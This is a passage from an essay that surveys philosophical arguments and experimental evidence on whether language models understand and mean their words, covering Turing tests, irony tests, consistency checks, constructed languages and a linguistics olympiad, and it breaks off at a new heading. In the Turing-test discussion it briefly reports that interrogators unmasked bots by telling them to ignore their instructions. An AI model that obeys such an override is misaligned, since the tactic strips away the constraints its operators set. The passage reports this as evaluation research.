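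Bender and Koller accepted that the octopus could manage small talk. In their scenario, A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. Later A writes that a bear is attacking and urgently asks for a way to fight it off with only some sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail here, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its continuations were no help.

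Unlike Block's argument, theirs therefore predicts a visible failure. Current models don't fail in this way. Given the message about the bear, a chatbot advises A to back away slowly, not to run, and to look as large as possible. It may also ask what kind of bear it is, because the advice differs. It can also suggest why a home-made catapult's coconuts fall short. Chatbots trained only on text could already do this by 2023, so training on pictures doesn't explain the ability.

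This success does not show that the octopus would have coped, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while an LLM's training text includes advice on bears and engineering manuals. But Bender and Koller's main claim covered any amount of text. They wrote that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*).

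Grindrod replies that statistical analysis is often used to find hidden variables that help explain the data, and that word meanings may be among them. In an early model that represented each word as a point in space, the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. This shows that a model can learn how meanings relate to one another, but not that its words are connected to things in the world.

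The octopus was supposed to reveal its ignorance by failing to give good advice about bears. Defenders of the argument can still say that a chatbot gives such advice without knowing what a bear is, and they may be right. But if success would not have counted as evidence of understanding, the example does not support the argument, which then rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

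Failure would not have proved much either. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children invent answers or cry over something an imaginary friend said, but nobody concludes that they have no minds.

### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs' words are meaningless because LLMs lack intentions. This argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what Sita said is still false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant.

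Sita needn't have thought about her intention. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and whichever concept led her to speak determines what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this an implicit intention, and they accept that implicit attitudes show in behaviour. They deny that LLMs have such intentions because of how LLMs work. They argue that an LLM encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever bat the text is about, and that its training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They add that the same type of network could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and that it cannot detect that its numbers stand for words.

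The first of these reasons is true only of the network's starting point. Grindrod explains, as do Stone and Stojnić, that later stages of the network revise each word's numbers in the light of the words around it. The numbers for "racket" move one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "banging". Such a network has something like Sita's two concepts, and whichever is active affects what it writes next. This does not show that the network intends to communicate anything. The point about amino acids would count equally against human brains, because brain cells also receive only chemical and electrical signals, whatever those signals are about.

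Stone and Stojnić dispute the other premise, that words need intentions. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point, so she said something false, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that an idea activates a group of related words in memory, and that sometimes the wrong one gets selected. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a person utters is the one this process selects, whatever the person intended, and that it carries its usual meaning. They think an LLM also selects words by a process that traces back, through its training text, to the people who first used those words. They compare the LLM to a chess program, whose output counts as moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

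But the contestant, like the doctor with the stopped watch, did have intentions. She meant to speak English and to say something about animals. Her slip shows that a word can be meaningful without an intention of its own, but it leaves open whether a system with no intentions at all can produce meaningful words.

Another dispute is about what determines who a pronoun refers to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" could be either woman, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can settle which. Stone and Stojnić reply with an odd sentence: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If intentions determined what pronouns refer to, the sentence would sound fine. The example is good evidence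 that grammar sometimes overrides intention. Grindrod warns, however, that accounts that don't appeal to intentions often rely on gestures, tone of voice or what is in view, and LLMs have little access to any of these.

### Meaning from other speakers and from designers

Grindrod thinks that if an LLM has no intentions, its sentences get their meaning instead from the language the model joins. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing named and can add information about it, from consumers, who only receive that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but still uses it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that LLMs are consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to drop that condition.

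Grindrod's other model is Ruth Millikan's theory that people keep repeating a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. A particular use of the word is meaningful if this usefulness helps to explain why someone or something produced it, so an ant's trail that happens to spell a word is not meaningful. Grindrod thinks an LLM's use of a word is meaningful because training made the LLM sensitive to the conditions in which people had found the word useful.

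*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the meaning of ChatGPT's output comes from its designers' intentions, and compares that output to an automated email. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL". The name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank had either in mind, because the bank set up the system to write to particular customers. ChatGPT's makers likewise designed it to give true and relevant answers. The essay denies that the model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training text, because training uses their sentences only as data about which words follow which. Part of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which adds nothing to the published descriptions it draws on.

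Cappelen and Dever reject the assumption that LLMs lack intentions. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and infer the beliefs, desires and intentions that usually go with understanding. Against people who call ChatGPT just autocomplete, they make much the same point as Millière and Buckner's about the redescription fallacy. The point is fair, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is more than autocomplete. Their observations are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the 1960s, people who typed to ELIZA, a program that turned their sentences into questions, felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Block's machine would invite the same observations as ChatGPT. Stone and Stojnić also object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT.

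### Names that nobody has used before

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald test the idea that LLMs, like libraries and photocopiers, only pass on what people have already written. Their test is whether an LLM can name something for the first time, which a model that only borrows meaning shouldn't be able to do.

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the idea that an LLM's output can borrow its meaning from text people wrote. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet even if the page blew into the copier by accident. New sentences can borrow their meaning too. A simple program that swaps one name for another might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program took both the words and the sentence structure from people. Lederman and Mahowald think an LLM does something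 similar on a larger scale. Its output makes sense because its training text does, and an LLM trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an LLM responds only to the statistics of text, not to whether it makes sense. They argue, much as Nissani does, that the same sentences with quite different meanings would have produced the same weights. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the sentences meant, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. They therefore need another reason to treat the LLM differently, such as how much it changes what it copies.

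In a harder case, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to play a game in which it chose a historical person, invented an unrelated name for that person and gave facts as clues. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there had called him Marion Starlight. In a second version, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before.

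Lederman and Mahowald consider four other groups of people from whom the name might borrow its reference, and find a problem with each:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in posttraining.** Models without that training could probably play the game too.
- **The designers.** One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre only in the chatbot's output.
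- **The user.** A program that generated random requests might happen to generate this one, and the name would still seem to refer to him.
- **The reader.** If a frog croaked something like "rain" before wet nights, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't have used the English word.

The problem for designers applies directly to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*.

Stone and Stojnić answer that coining a name needs no intention, even when a person does it. Suppose a friend playing the game means the politician Paul Barras by "Marion Starlight", but muddles the history and gives clues that fit Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić hold that the friend's text is about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because if the friend later revealed the answer, the other players would complain that the clues were wrong, and the clues could only be wrong if the name stood for Barras.

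Two possibilities remain. One is that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone and readers merely find a person who fits. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view. The other is that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. They use "intended" in an undemanding sense like Dennett's, which doesn't require consciousness and in which rabbits and fish may have intentions. They count the game as some evidence that LLMs have intentions.

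A tester could get better evidence by stopping the game after the model introduces the name but before it gives any clues. She could continue the conversation from that point many times, asking each time who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied widely, the model had not yet chosen anyone, and the clues alone would have determined whom the name referred to. If the answers agreed, she would still need to check that the model doesn't choose Robespierre whenever anyone proposes this game.

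### What a judge can require

Behaviour can be evidence about more of these conditions than one would expect from the arguments. Long, unpredictable conversations are evidence that a system is not just retrieving stored answers. Tests like the one with Marion Starlight provide evidence about whether a system has intentions in Lederman and Mahowald's sense. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, implicit intentions should also show in what a system does.

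Other conditions concern facts that no transcript contains. A judge has to consult training records and documents to learn where a system's words came from and what its designers wanted. Behaviour can narrow down which process produced a reply, but engineers have to examine the network to identify it. Searle thought that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. Nobody has said what test would detect these powers, so a judge who adopts his condition has decided against LLMs before looking at any evidence.

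Each condition also has consequences for people. If understanding depends on the right process in the head, we have never properly checked that our friends understand us. We reasonably assume they do because their brains are like ours, but we can't assume this of an LLM for the same reason. If every word needed its own intention, slips of the tongue would mean nothing, and the quiz contestant would have given no wrong answer to lose a point for. Nobody alive could refer to Aristotle if borrowed reference didn't count.

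People do meet the weaker requirement that a speaker have some intentions of its own and, as Davidson held, some words that it did not get entirely second-hand. So we can apply this requirement to LLMs without ruling out human speakers. On Grindrod's account, which treats LLMs as consumers of every name, a text-only model's sentences would be meaningful but the model would not meet the requirement. A software agent that creates a new file, names it and keeps using the name correctly has a better claim to meet it.

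## Grading the evidence from conversation and text

LLMs can do anything from writing a correct sentence to working out the grammar of a language they have hardly met, and some of this tells a judge much more than the rest. Three questions help to grade any piece of verbal behaviour:

1. Which criterion does it bear on?
2. Could the result come from text the model had seen, or from a shallow cue, meaning a superficial feature that happens to go with the right answer?
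3. Does it survive rewording?

Suppose a tester asks a model what a dinner guest wants when she says "Can you pass the salt?" The model answers that she wants the salt and isn't asking about anyone's abilities. This bears on understanding, because someone who understands a language can often tell what a speaker wants when the words don't state it. But linguists have used this sentence as an example for decades, so the model may have read the answer. The tester could instead invent a guest who says "If I reach for that, my sleeve will end up in the gravy." The tester could then vary the wording and the scene, because a memorised answer would not follow these changes. The model should still answer that she wants the salt when she rephrases the remark, but should answer that she wants the bread when the tester moves the salt next to her plate and puts the bread out of reach.

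Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner stress that either can occur without the other. A model can do well without the ability because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in its training data. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored zero in a 2026 linguistics contest, but it had put its answers in the required format only 21% of the time.

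A result is weak evidence that a model meets a criterion if an easy rival explanation remains, moderate evidence if the test excludes some rival explanations, and strong evidence if it excludes the most likely ones.

### Grammatical sentences

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not. Probably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he expected any statistical model to reject both. LLMs are statistical models that write grammatical English, but showing that they have learned the grammar takes some care.

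A tester can't measure a model's grasp of grammar just by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), the article to which Lupyan and Bolhuis and colleagues were replying, illustrates this with GPT-2, a 2019 model. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

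Testers use minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A program that only counts short sequences of words would need sequences of five words to connect "keys" with "are", and it fails if testers put more words between them. GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability in all but a few cases, on sentences where people produce the right form 85% of the time.

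Futrell and Mahowald mention that a simple word-counting model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. Researchers can exclude this kind of shortcut by controlling the text a model is trained on. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

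Fluent text is strong evidence that models learn grammar but weak evidence that they understand what they write. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) separates formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the ability to use the language in real situations. GPT-2 had much formal competence but little functional competence. When asked to continue "The meaning of life is", it wrote "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

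### Passing for human

Newer models make so much more sense that people often take them for human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the test with students and people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A later version with new participants lasted 15 minutes. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

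| Machine | Persona | Length of game | Interrogators chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
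| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win 50% of the time, so the models with personas passed. The scores are still poor evidence of understanding. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the network, and a few lines about slang probably did not double its understanding of English. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

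GPT-4.5 also beat the real people it played against, which couldn't happen if the test measured how human a player is. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited style more often than any other reason for their choices. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the models' success, since the machine has to beat a real person in a direct comparison. But interrogators can base that comparison on style too.

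Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found the same weakness in Finland. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Judges could ask anything, for as long as they liked, and saw one answer from a person and one of about the same length from the model. In 36 games, judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, judges may still have a modest ability to tell the two apart. When they relied on wording and grammar, they were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They did better when they asked about a player's memories and tastes or tested for known weaknesses of LLMs.

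Human judges can also miss real differences between human and model text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories. People who saw one answer of each kind did only a little better than chance at telling which was which. A simple statistical program that used features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition was right 92.5% of the time. It had been right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4's answers, so the newer model does write more like people. But a model whose punctuation identifies it may still understand the story perfectly well, so failing a Turing test is no better as evidence about understanding than passing one.

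Results also depend on how hard people try. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a large online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against bots. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person talks to the machine, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for particular failures. Most of the online games were friendly conversation. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators were those who typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions. Rapaport thinks that whether a machine passes has little bearing on whether people should take its output at face value.

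### Irony, hints and indirect requests

Someone who says "Lovely weather for a picnic" in a downpour means the opposite, and someone who says "It's getting late" may mean that the guests should go home. A hearer works this out by considering what the speaker could be trying to get across. Recognising that intention is the hearer's half of Grice's account. Tests of implied meaning measure this ability, so they bear on understanding more directly than the Turing test does.

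In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tests that psychologists use with people, and compared their results with those of 1,907 people. Because the published tests might have been in the models' training data, they also wrote new items with the same logic. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony and indirect requests. It did badly on stories in which a character says something hurtful without realising it, whereas Llama 2 did better than people on these.

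The last two results were misleading. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the character had known that the remark would hurt, it tended to reply that there was no way to tell from the story. When they asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it had been overcautious rather than missing the point. Llama 2 tended to say that characters didn't know things, which happened to be right in these stories, but it kept doing so in altered stories where the character probably did know. The researchers learned much more from varying the wording and content than from the original scores.

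These models are now old. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 one of the same tests, a set of stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding called Strange Stories. They compared the style of the answers but did not mark them right or wrong. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because psychologists have published and discussed versions of these stories since the 1990s.

An agent that acts on requests could provide better evidence. Suppose a user whose calendar shows a meeting at 8:30 on Thursday tells the agent "My flight lands at nine on Thursday". The agent should offer to move the meeting, but not if the meeting is at three. The tester can invent any number of such remarks and judge from the agent's actions what it took each one to imply, without asking it to explain. On present results, success at inferring implied meaning is moderate evidence of understanding when testers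 use new items, and weak evidence when they use published ones.

### Consistency

Davidson's interpreter can attribute a belief to a speaker only if it fits with the speaker's other beliefs. Rorty's observer also needs consistency, because taking a system's words to mean what ours do lets us predict its behaviour only if the system treats different wordings of the same thing alike. So answers count as evidence under both criteria when they stay the same under rewording and are consistent with their implications.

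Zhao and colleagues' experiment happens to contain a good test of this. Each pair of answers came from one person and one AI, so "Which did the AI write?" and "Which did the person write?" are two ways of asking the same thing. They asked people and the models both questions, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and negative scores are worse.

| Judge | Answers judged | "Which did the AI write?" | "Which did the person write?" |
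|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's and people's | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5's and people's | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| People | GPT-4's and people's | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5's and people's | 0.77 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer both when asked which came from an AI and when asked which came from a person. In effect, it treated length as a sign of an AI in the first case and of a person in the second, so no interpreter could say what it believed about long answers. GPT-5 gave nearly the same judgements about who wrote each answer under both questions. The wording also affected people, so a language user need not be perfectly consistent.

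GPT-5 was less good at explaining its choices. The features it mentioned only partly matched those that predicted what it chose, while people's explanations matched their choices better. A judge who wants a speaker to be able to give reasons for what it says should therefore check those reasons against its behaviour.

Testers can also check whether a model accepts what follows from its own answers. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother should be able to say who her son is. GPT-4 seems to have stored many such facts in the direction its training text stated them. Models could reverse a fact when it was stated in the conversation, so they could make the inference but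 could not always retrieve the fact. This is a reason to be careful about attributing a belief to a model based on its answer to one question.

Consistency across rewordings is moderate evidence that a model meets Davidson's and Rorty's criteria. The evidence is stronger when the rewordings are less predictable, because a model trained on many phrasings of a fact can repeat those phrasings.

### New words in the middle of a conversation

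A model can rely less on memory when it meets a new word or a new use of an old one. Coping with either requires what Davidson called a passing theory. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, includes an early attempt to test this. After reading that to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited while playing tag and started doing "farduddles". It made the word plural and used it in a suitable context. But the definition had already given it the topic, and one good sentence doesn't show that it would have kept using the word with that meaning.

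Critics of LLMs have tried harder words. One group asked models to pretend that "glart" can refer to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. In their reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, admit that they weren't sure of the answer themselves, although both are professional linguists. They tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6. It gave the answer the critics had intended and added that a different answer might be right if "glart" worked like "like" and not like "please". ("The film pleases me" and "I like the film" put the same two things in opposite places.)

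This is impressive, but Futrell and Mahowald warn against judging a model by single prompts. They also doubt that such questions test ordinary language use. Many fluent speakers would be baffled by them, and a model may answer questions about grammar in quite a different way from the way it writes sentences. A failure on "glart" would have been weak evidence against understanding for the same reasons.

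A better test would use a word in a new sense without defining it or mentioning grammar. Suppose a user complains that "the walrus is out of toner again", and the model has to infer that the walrus is the office printer. Twenty messages later, the user asks whether the walrus will fit on a shelf 50 centimetres wide, and the model should answer based on the size of a printer. If the user then describes a trip to the zoo, the model should take "walrus" to mean the animal again. "Walrus" doesn't sound like "printer", so the simple mechanism Koťátko described for Mrs Malaprop would not help.

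The picture games with baskets and tangrams come closest to measuring this, because the partners settle on new names for the figures. Models did well with copies of themselves and less well with people. Together with the results from single prompts, this makes the handling of new words moderate evidence for a passing theory. A single apt reply is weak evidence, because it might be a lucky continuation.

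### Ciphers, constructed languages and a grammar book

Asking a model to analyse a whole language it doesn't know tests it on a larger scale, but it also puts the model in the interpreter's place instead of Kurt's. Success is some evidence that the model can understand others, but only indirect evidence about whether it means something by its own words.

If a model decodes a letter written in a historical cipher that nobody had solved, it can't have memorised the solution.

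But this would not be radical interpretation. A cipher disguises text written in a language people already know. Most wrong keys produce gibberish and the right one produces readable sentences, so the solver can tell when she has succeeded. Davidson's interpreter has no such check. She already has the speaker's sentences in plain form but has no idea what they mean.

Constructed languages, which people have invented, look more promising. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 of them, including Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Elvish languages. It scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of letters and words they shared with a correct translation. The ten models with public weights averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones, but 14.5 from languages with vocabularies invented from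 scratch.

A sentence in Interlingua begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", and most readers of English can guess that it says all human beings are born free. They may also recognise it from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In Kotava the same sentence begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf", which has no familiar words to guess from. Where Jeong and colleagues could search a model's training text, they found that scores on the languages with borrowed vocabulary rose with the amount of text the model had seen, while scores on the others hardly rose. Translating an existing constructed language is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out a new one.

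A better test would use a real language that hardly appears online and give the model materials to learn it from. Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua, became the standard case. *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), by Tanzer and colleagues, gave models a Kalamang grammar, a word list and example sentences. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same materials, counts 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. On a similar scale of overlap, the best model in 2023 scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from those materials.

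*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tested whether models learn more from the book's grammatical explanations or from its example sentences. It gave models one or the other, and almost all the benefit came from the examples. One example is "bal se sorat koraru", which means "the dog has bitten the fish". A model that has seen it can translate much of a new sentence about a dog by matching words, without applying any rule explained in the book.

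Jeong and colleagues' results also suggest that the models' scores depend heavily on vocabulary. When they gave a small recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, the dictionary entries closest to the words in each sentence, its scores rose by 9.8 points for the languages with invented vocabularies and by 5.1 for the others. Using a list of new words correctly is a real ability, but it doesn't require the model to discover how the language works. The Kalamang results are moderate evidence of learning from unfamiliar material, but weak evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 could follow a grammar.

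### Working out the rules

A tester has to ask a model to state rules to find out whether it can discover them. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, in *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised in 2025), wrote 90 new English sentences and 30 sets of invented words, so that no model could have read the answers. Each set had 40 words and followed one rule of pronunciation. For example, a *p* might become a *b* between two vowels. The model had to name the sound that changes, what it changes into, and where. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, and a majority decided each mark.

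One of the English sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. All four models replied that it was ambiguous. This shows little, because every sentence in that part of the test was ambiguous, and a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. Only o1 also drew correct diagrams of both structures. It did far better than the others on the diagrams and on the invented words, and Beguš and colleagues suggest that its step-by-step reasoning was the reason. They expect their test to be useful only until companies train new models on it, which is true of any published test.

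Longer puzzles remained hard for a while. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes studies in which models had trouble with problems from linguistics competitions. The models did better when the unfamiliar language resembled English and worse when its words had many grammatical parts. According to *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), even strong models struggled to infer abstract rules in earlier benchmarks.

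The contest that Sánchez and colleagues describe shows how far this has changed. Every year the International Linguistics Olympiad gives school students problems in languages they have almost certainly never met. A typical problem lists sentences with their translations, and contestants must work out the rules, explain them and translate new sentences. In 2026 the languages included Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Iquito and Komnzo. The organisers ran models on the new problems, which they kept hidden from the contest's participants. Members of the official jury then marked five sets of answers by the rules used for the students, without knowing which system had written them.

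Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0, and would have come fourth among the 255 students. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for a silver medal. But not all LLMs have this ability. Taking the best answer to each task from four mid-sized open models gave a combined score of only 20.3, below at least half of the students. The best entry that ran on one small processor scored 5.9.

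Even if the problems were not in the models' training data, information about the languages might have been. In the first of two checks for this, Sánchez and colleagues gave nine large models multiple-choice questions about the languages and their words. Opus 4.8 did best on the olympiad problems but not on these questions. It averaged 69% on the questions, while GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 both got 83%. On an automatic score for the olympiad problems, Opus 4.8 got 75.1, compared with 52.2 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 45.2 for Kimi K2.6.

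They also removed the languages' names and background from the problems. Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by 3 points, which could easily be chance. Across seven models, only Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, showed a clear drop, of about 6 points. Prior knowledge may have helped the models a little with Yélî Dnye, but they still did worse on it than on most of the other languages.

The jury's comments on the answers are as useful as the scores. In several tasks, Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms colour words, then gave the right one in another, apparently without detecting the conflict. This may be partly because the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task. But the jury noticed more widely that models worked from one task to the next, while students usually built one compact analysis that covered all the data. Even the best models missed broad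 patterns, such as an *-a-* that marks one kind of past tense in Komnzo, and they sometimes invented complicated rules to preserve a mistaken analysis. Weaker models made up words and sounds that did not appear in the problem.

Writing a language was also harder than reading it. The leading models averaged about 28% when translating from English into Komnzo, though some could translate well in the other direction. A model can rely on what people are likely to say when it reads, but it has to get every word ending right when it writes.

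This is strong evidence that the best models can work out how an unfamiliar language is put together. The problems were new, the jury gave marks for explanations as well as answers, and the checks make it unlikely that prior knowledge accounts for the results. The task is still easier than radical interpretation, because the problems come with English translations, whereas Davidson's interpreter had to work out what sentences mean by observing the conditions, such as rain, in which speakers use them.

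### Whether formal and functional competence still fit the results

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish knowing a language from using it to get things done because the two depend on different parts of the human brain. Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess, do arithmetic and deal with complicated social situations. Brain scans of healthy people show that the areas that process language do not respond to arithmetic or logical puzzles.

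Distinguishing formal from functional competence guards against inferring that a system thinks well because it writes well, as ELIZA's users did, or that it has not learned a language because it reasons badly. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly reached human level in formal competence, at least in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. They counted formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding as functional competence.

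The distinction between formal and functional language skills is still useful for grading, because it explains why perfect grammar is weak evidence of anything else. But the verdict of 2024 no longer fits current models. Models that prove open mathematical conjectures don't have patchy formal reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks on request use language to get things done. The remaining weaknesses include both functional skills, such as adjusting to a human partner, and formal ones, such as producing correct forms in Komnzo.

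The olympiad is hard to classify as a test of language or of reasoning. Its problems are about the rules of a language, but people solve them mainly by reasoning, and o1's success with invented words suggests that models do too. Brain scans can show whether a person is using the brain's systems for language or for reasoning. An LLM doesn't necessarily have the same division, and finding out would require looking inside the network.

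Functional competence would not be enough for Davidson either, because of his history condition. Each grade below applies only to the criterion in its row.

| Behaviour | Criterion served | Main rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing grammatical sentences | Understanding | Knowledge of form without a grasp of content | Weak |
| Passing for human | Understanding | A persona and style that fit people's expectations | Weak |
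| Interpreting irony, hints and indirect requests in new examples | Understanding; the hearer's half of Grice's account | Stock situations and habits of answering | Moderate |
| Giving consistent answers under rewording and across inferences | Davidson's connected beliefs; Rorty's usefulness in prediction | Having read the same fact in many forms | Moderate |
| Keeping to a new or misused word | Davidson's passing theory | A supplied definition, or a guess from similar words | Moderate |
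| Solving historical ciphers | Radical interpretation | Searching for a key to a known language | Weak |
| Translating existing constructed languages | Ability to interpret an unfamiliar language | Borrowed vocabulary and earlier exposure | Weak |
| Translating Kalamang with a grammar book | Ability to interpret an unfamiliar language | Matching words in the example sentences | Moderate |
| Solving and explaining new olympiad problems | Ability to interpret an unfamiliar language | Prior knowledge of the languages | Strong |

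## Using what is known about the source of the signals

The source of some words affects how seriously we should take a rival explanation of them. Suppose a visitor knocks on a door and hears "Come in". If a person in the room said it, she has been invited in. If it came from a play on the radio, an actor said it, but not to her. It could also be a recording set off by her knock, or a parrot. These could all sound the same, so she uses what she knows about people, radios, recordings and parrots to tell them apart.

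Knowledge about the source of a signal can be out of date. The animal behaviour researcher Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name the colour, shape or material of objects, including new ones, and he was right about 80% of the time. Many people think parrots only repeat what they hear, but Alex's results make "it's only a parrot" a weaker objection than it used to be. According to Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?*, Pepperberg now uses work like this to question assumptions about extraterrestrial messages.

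### A pulse every 1.337 seconds

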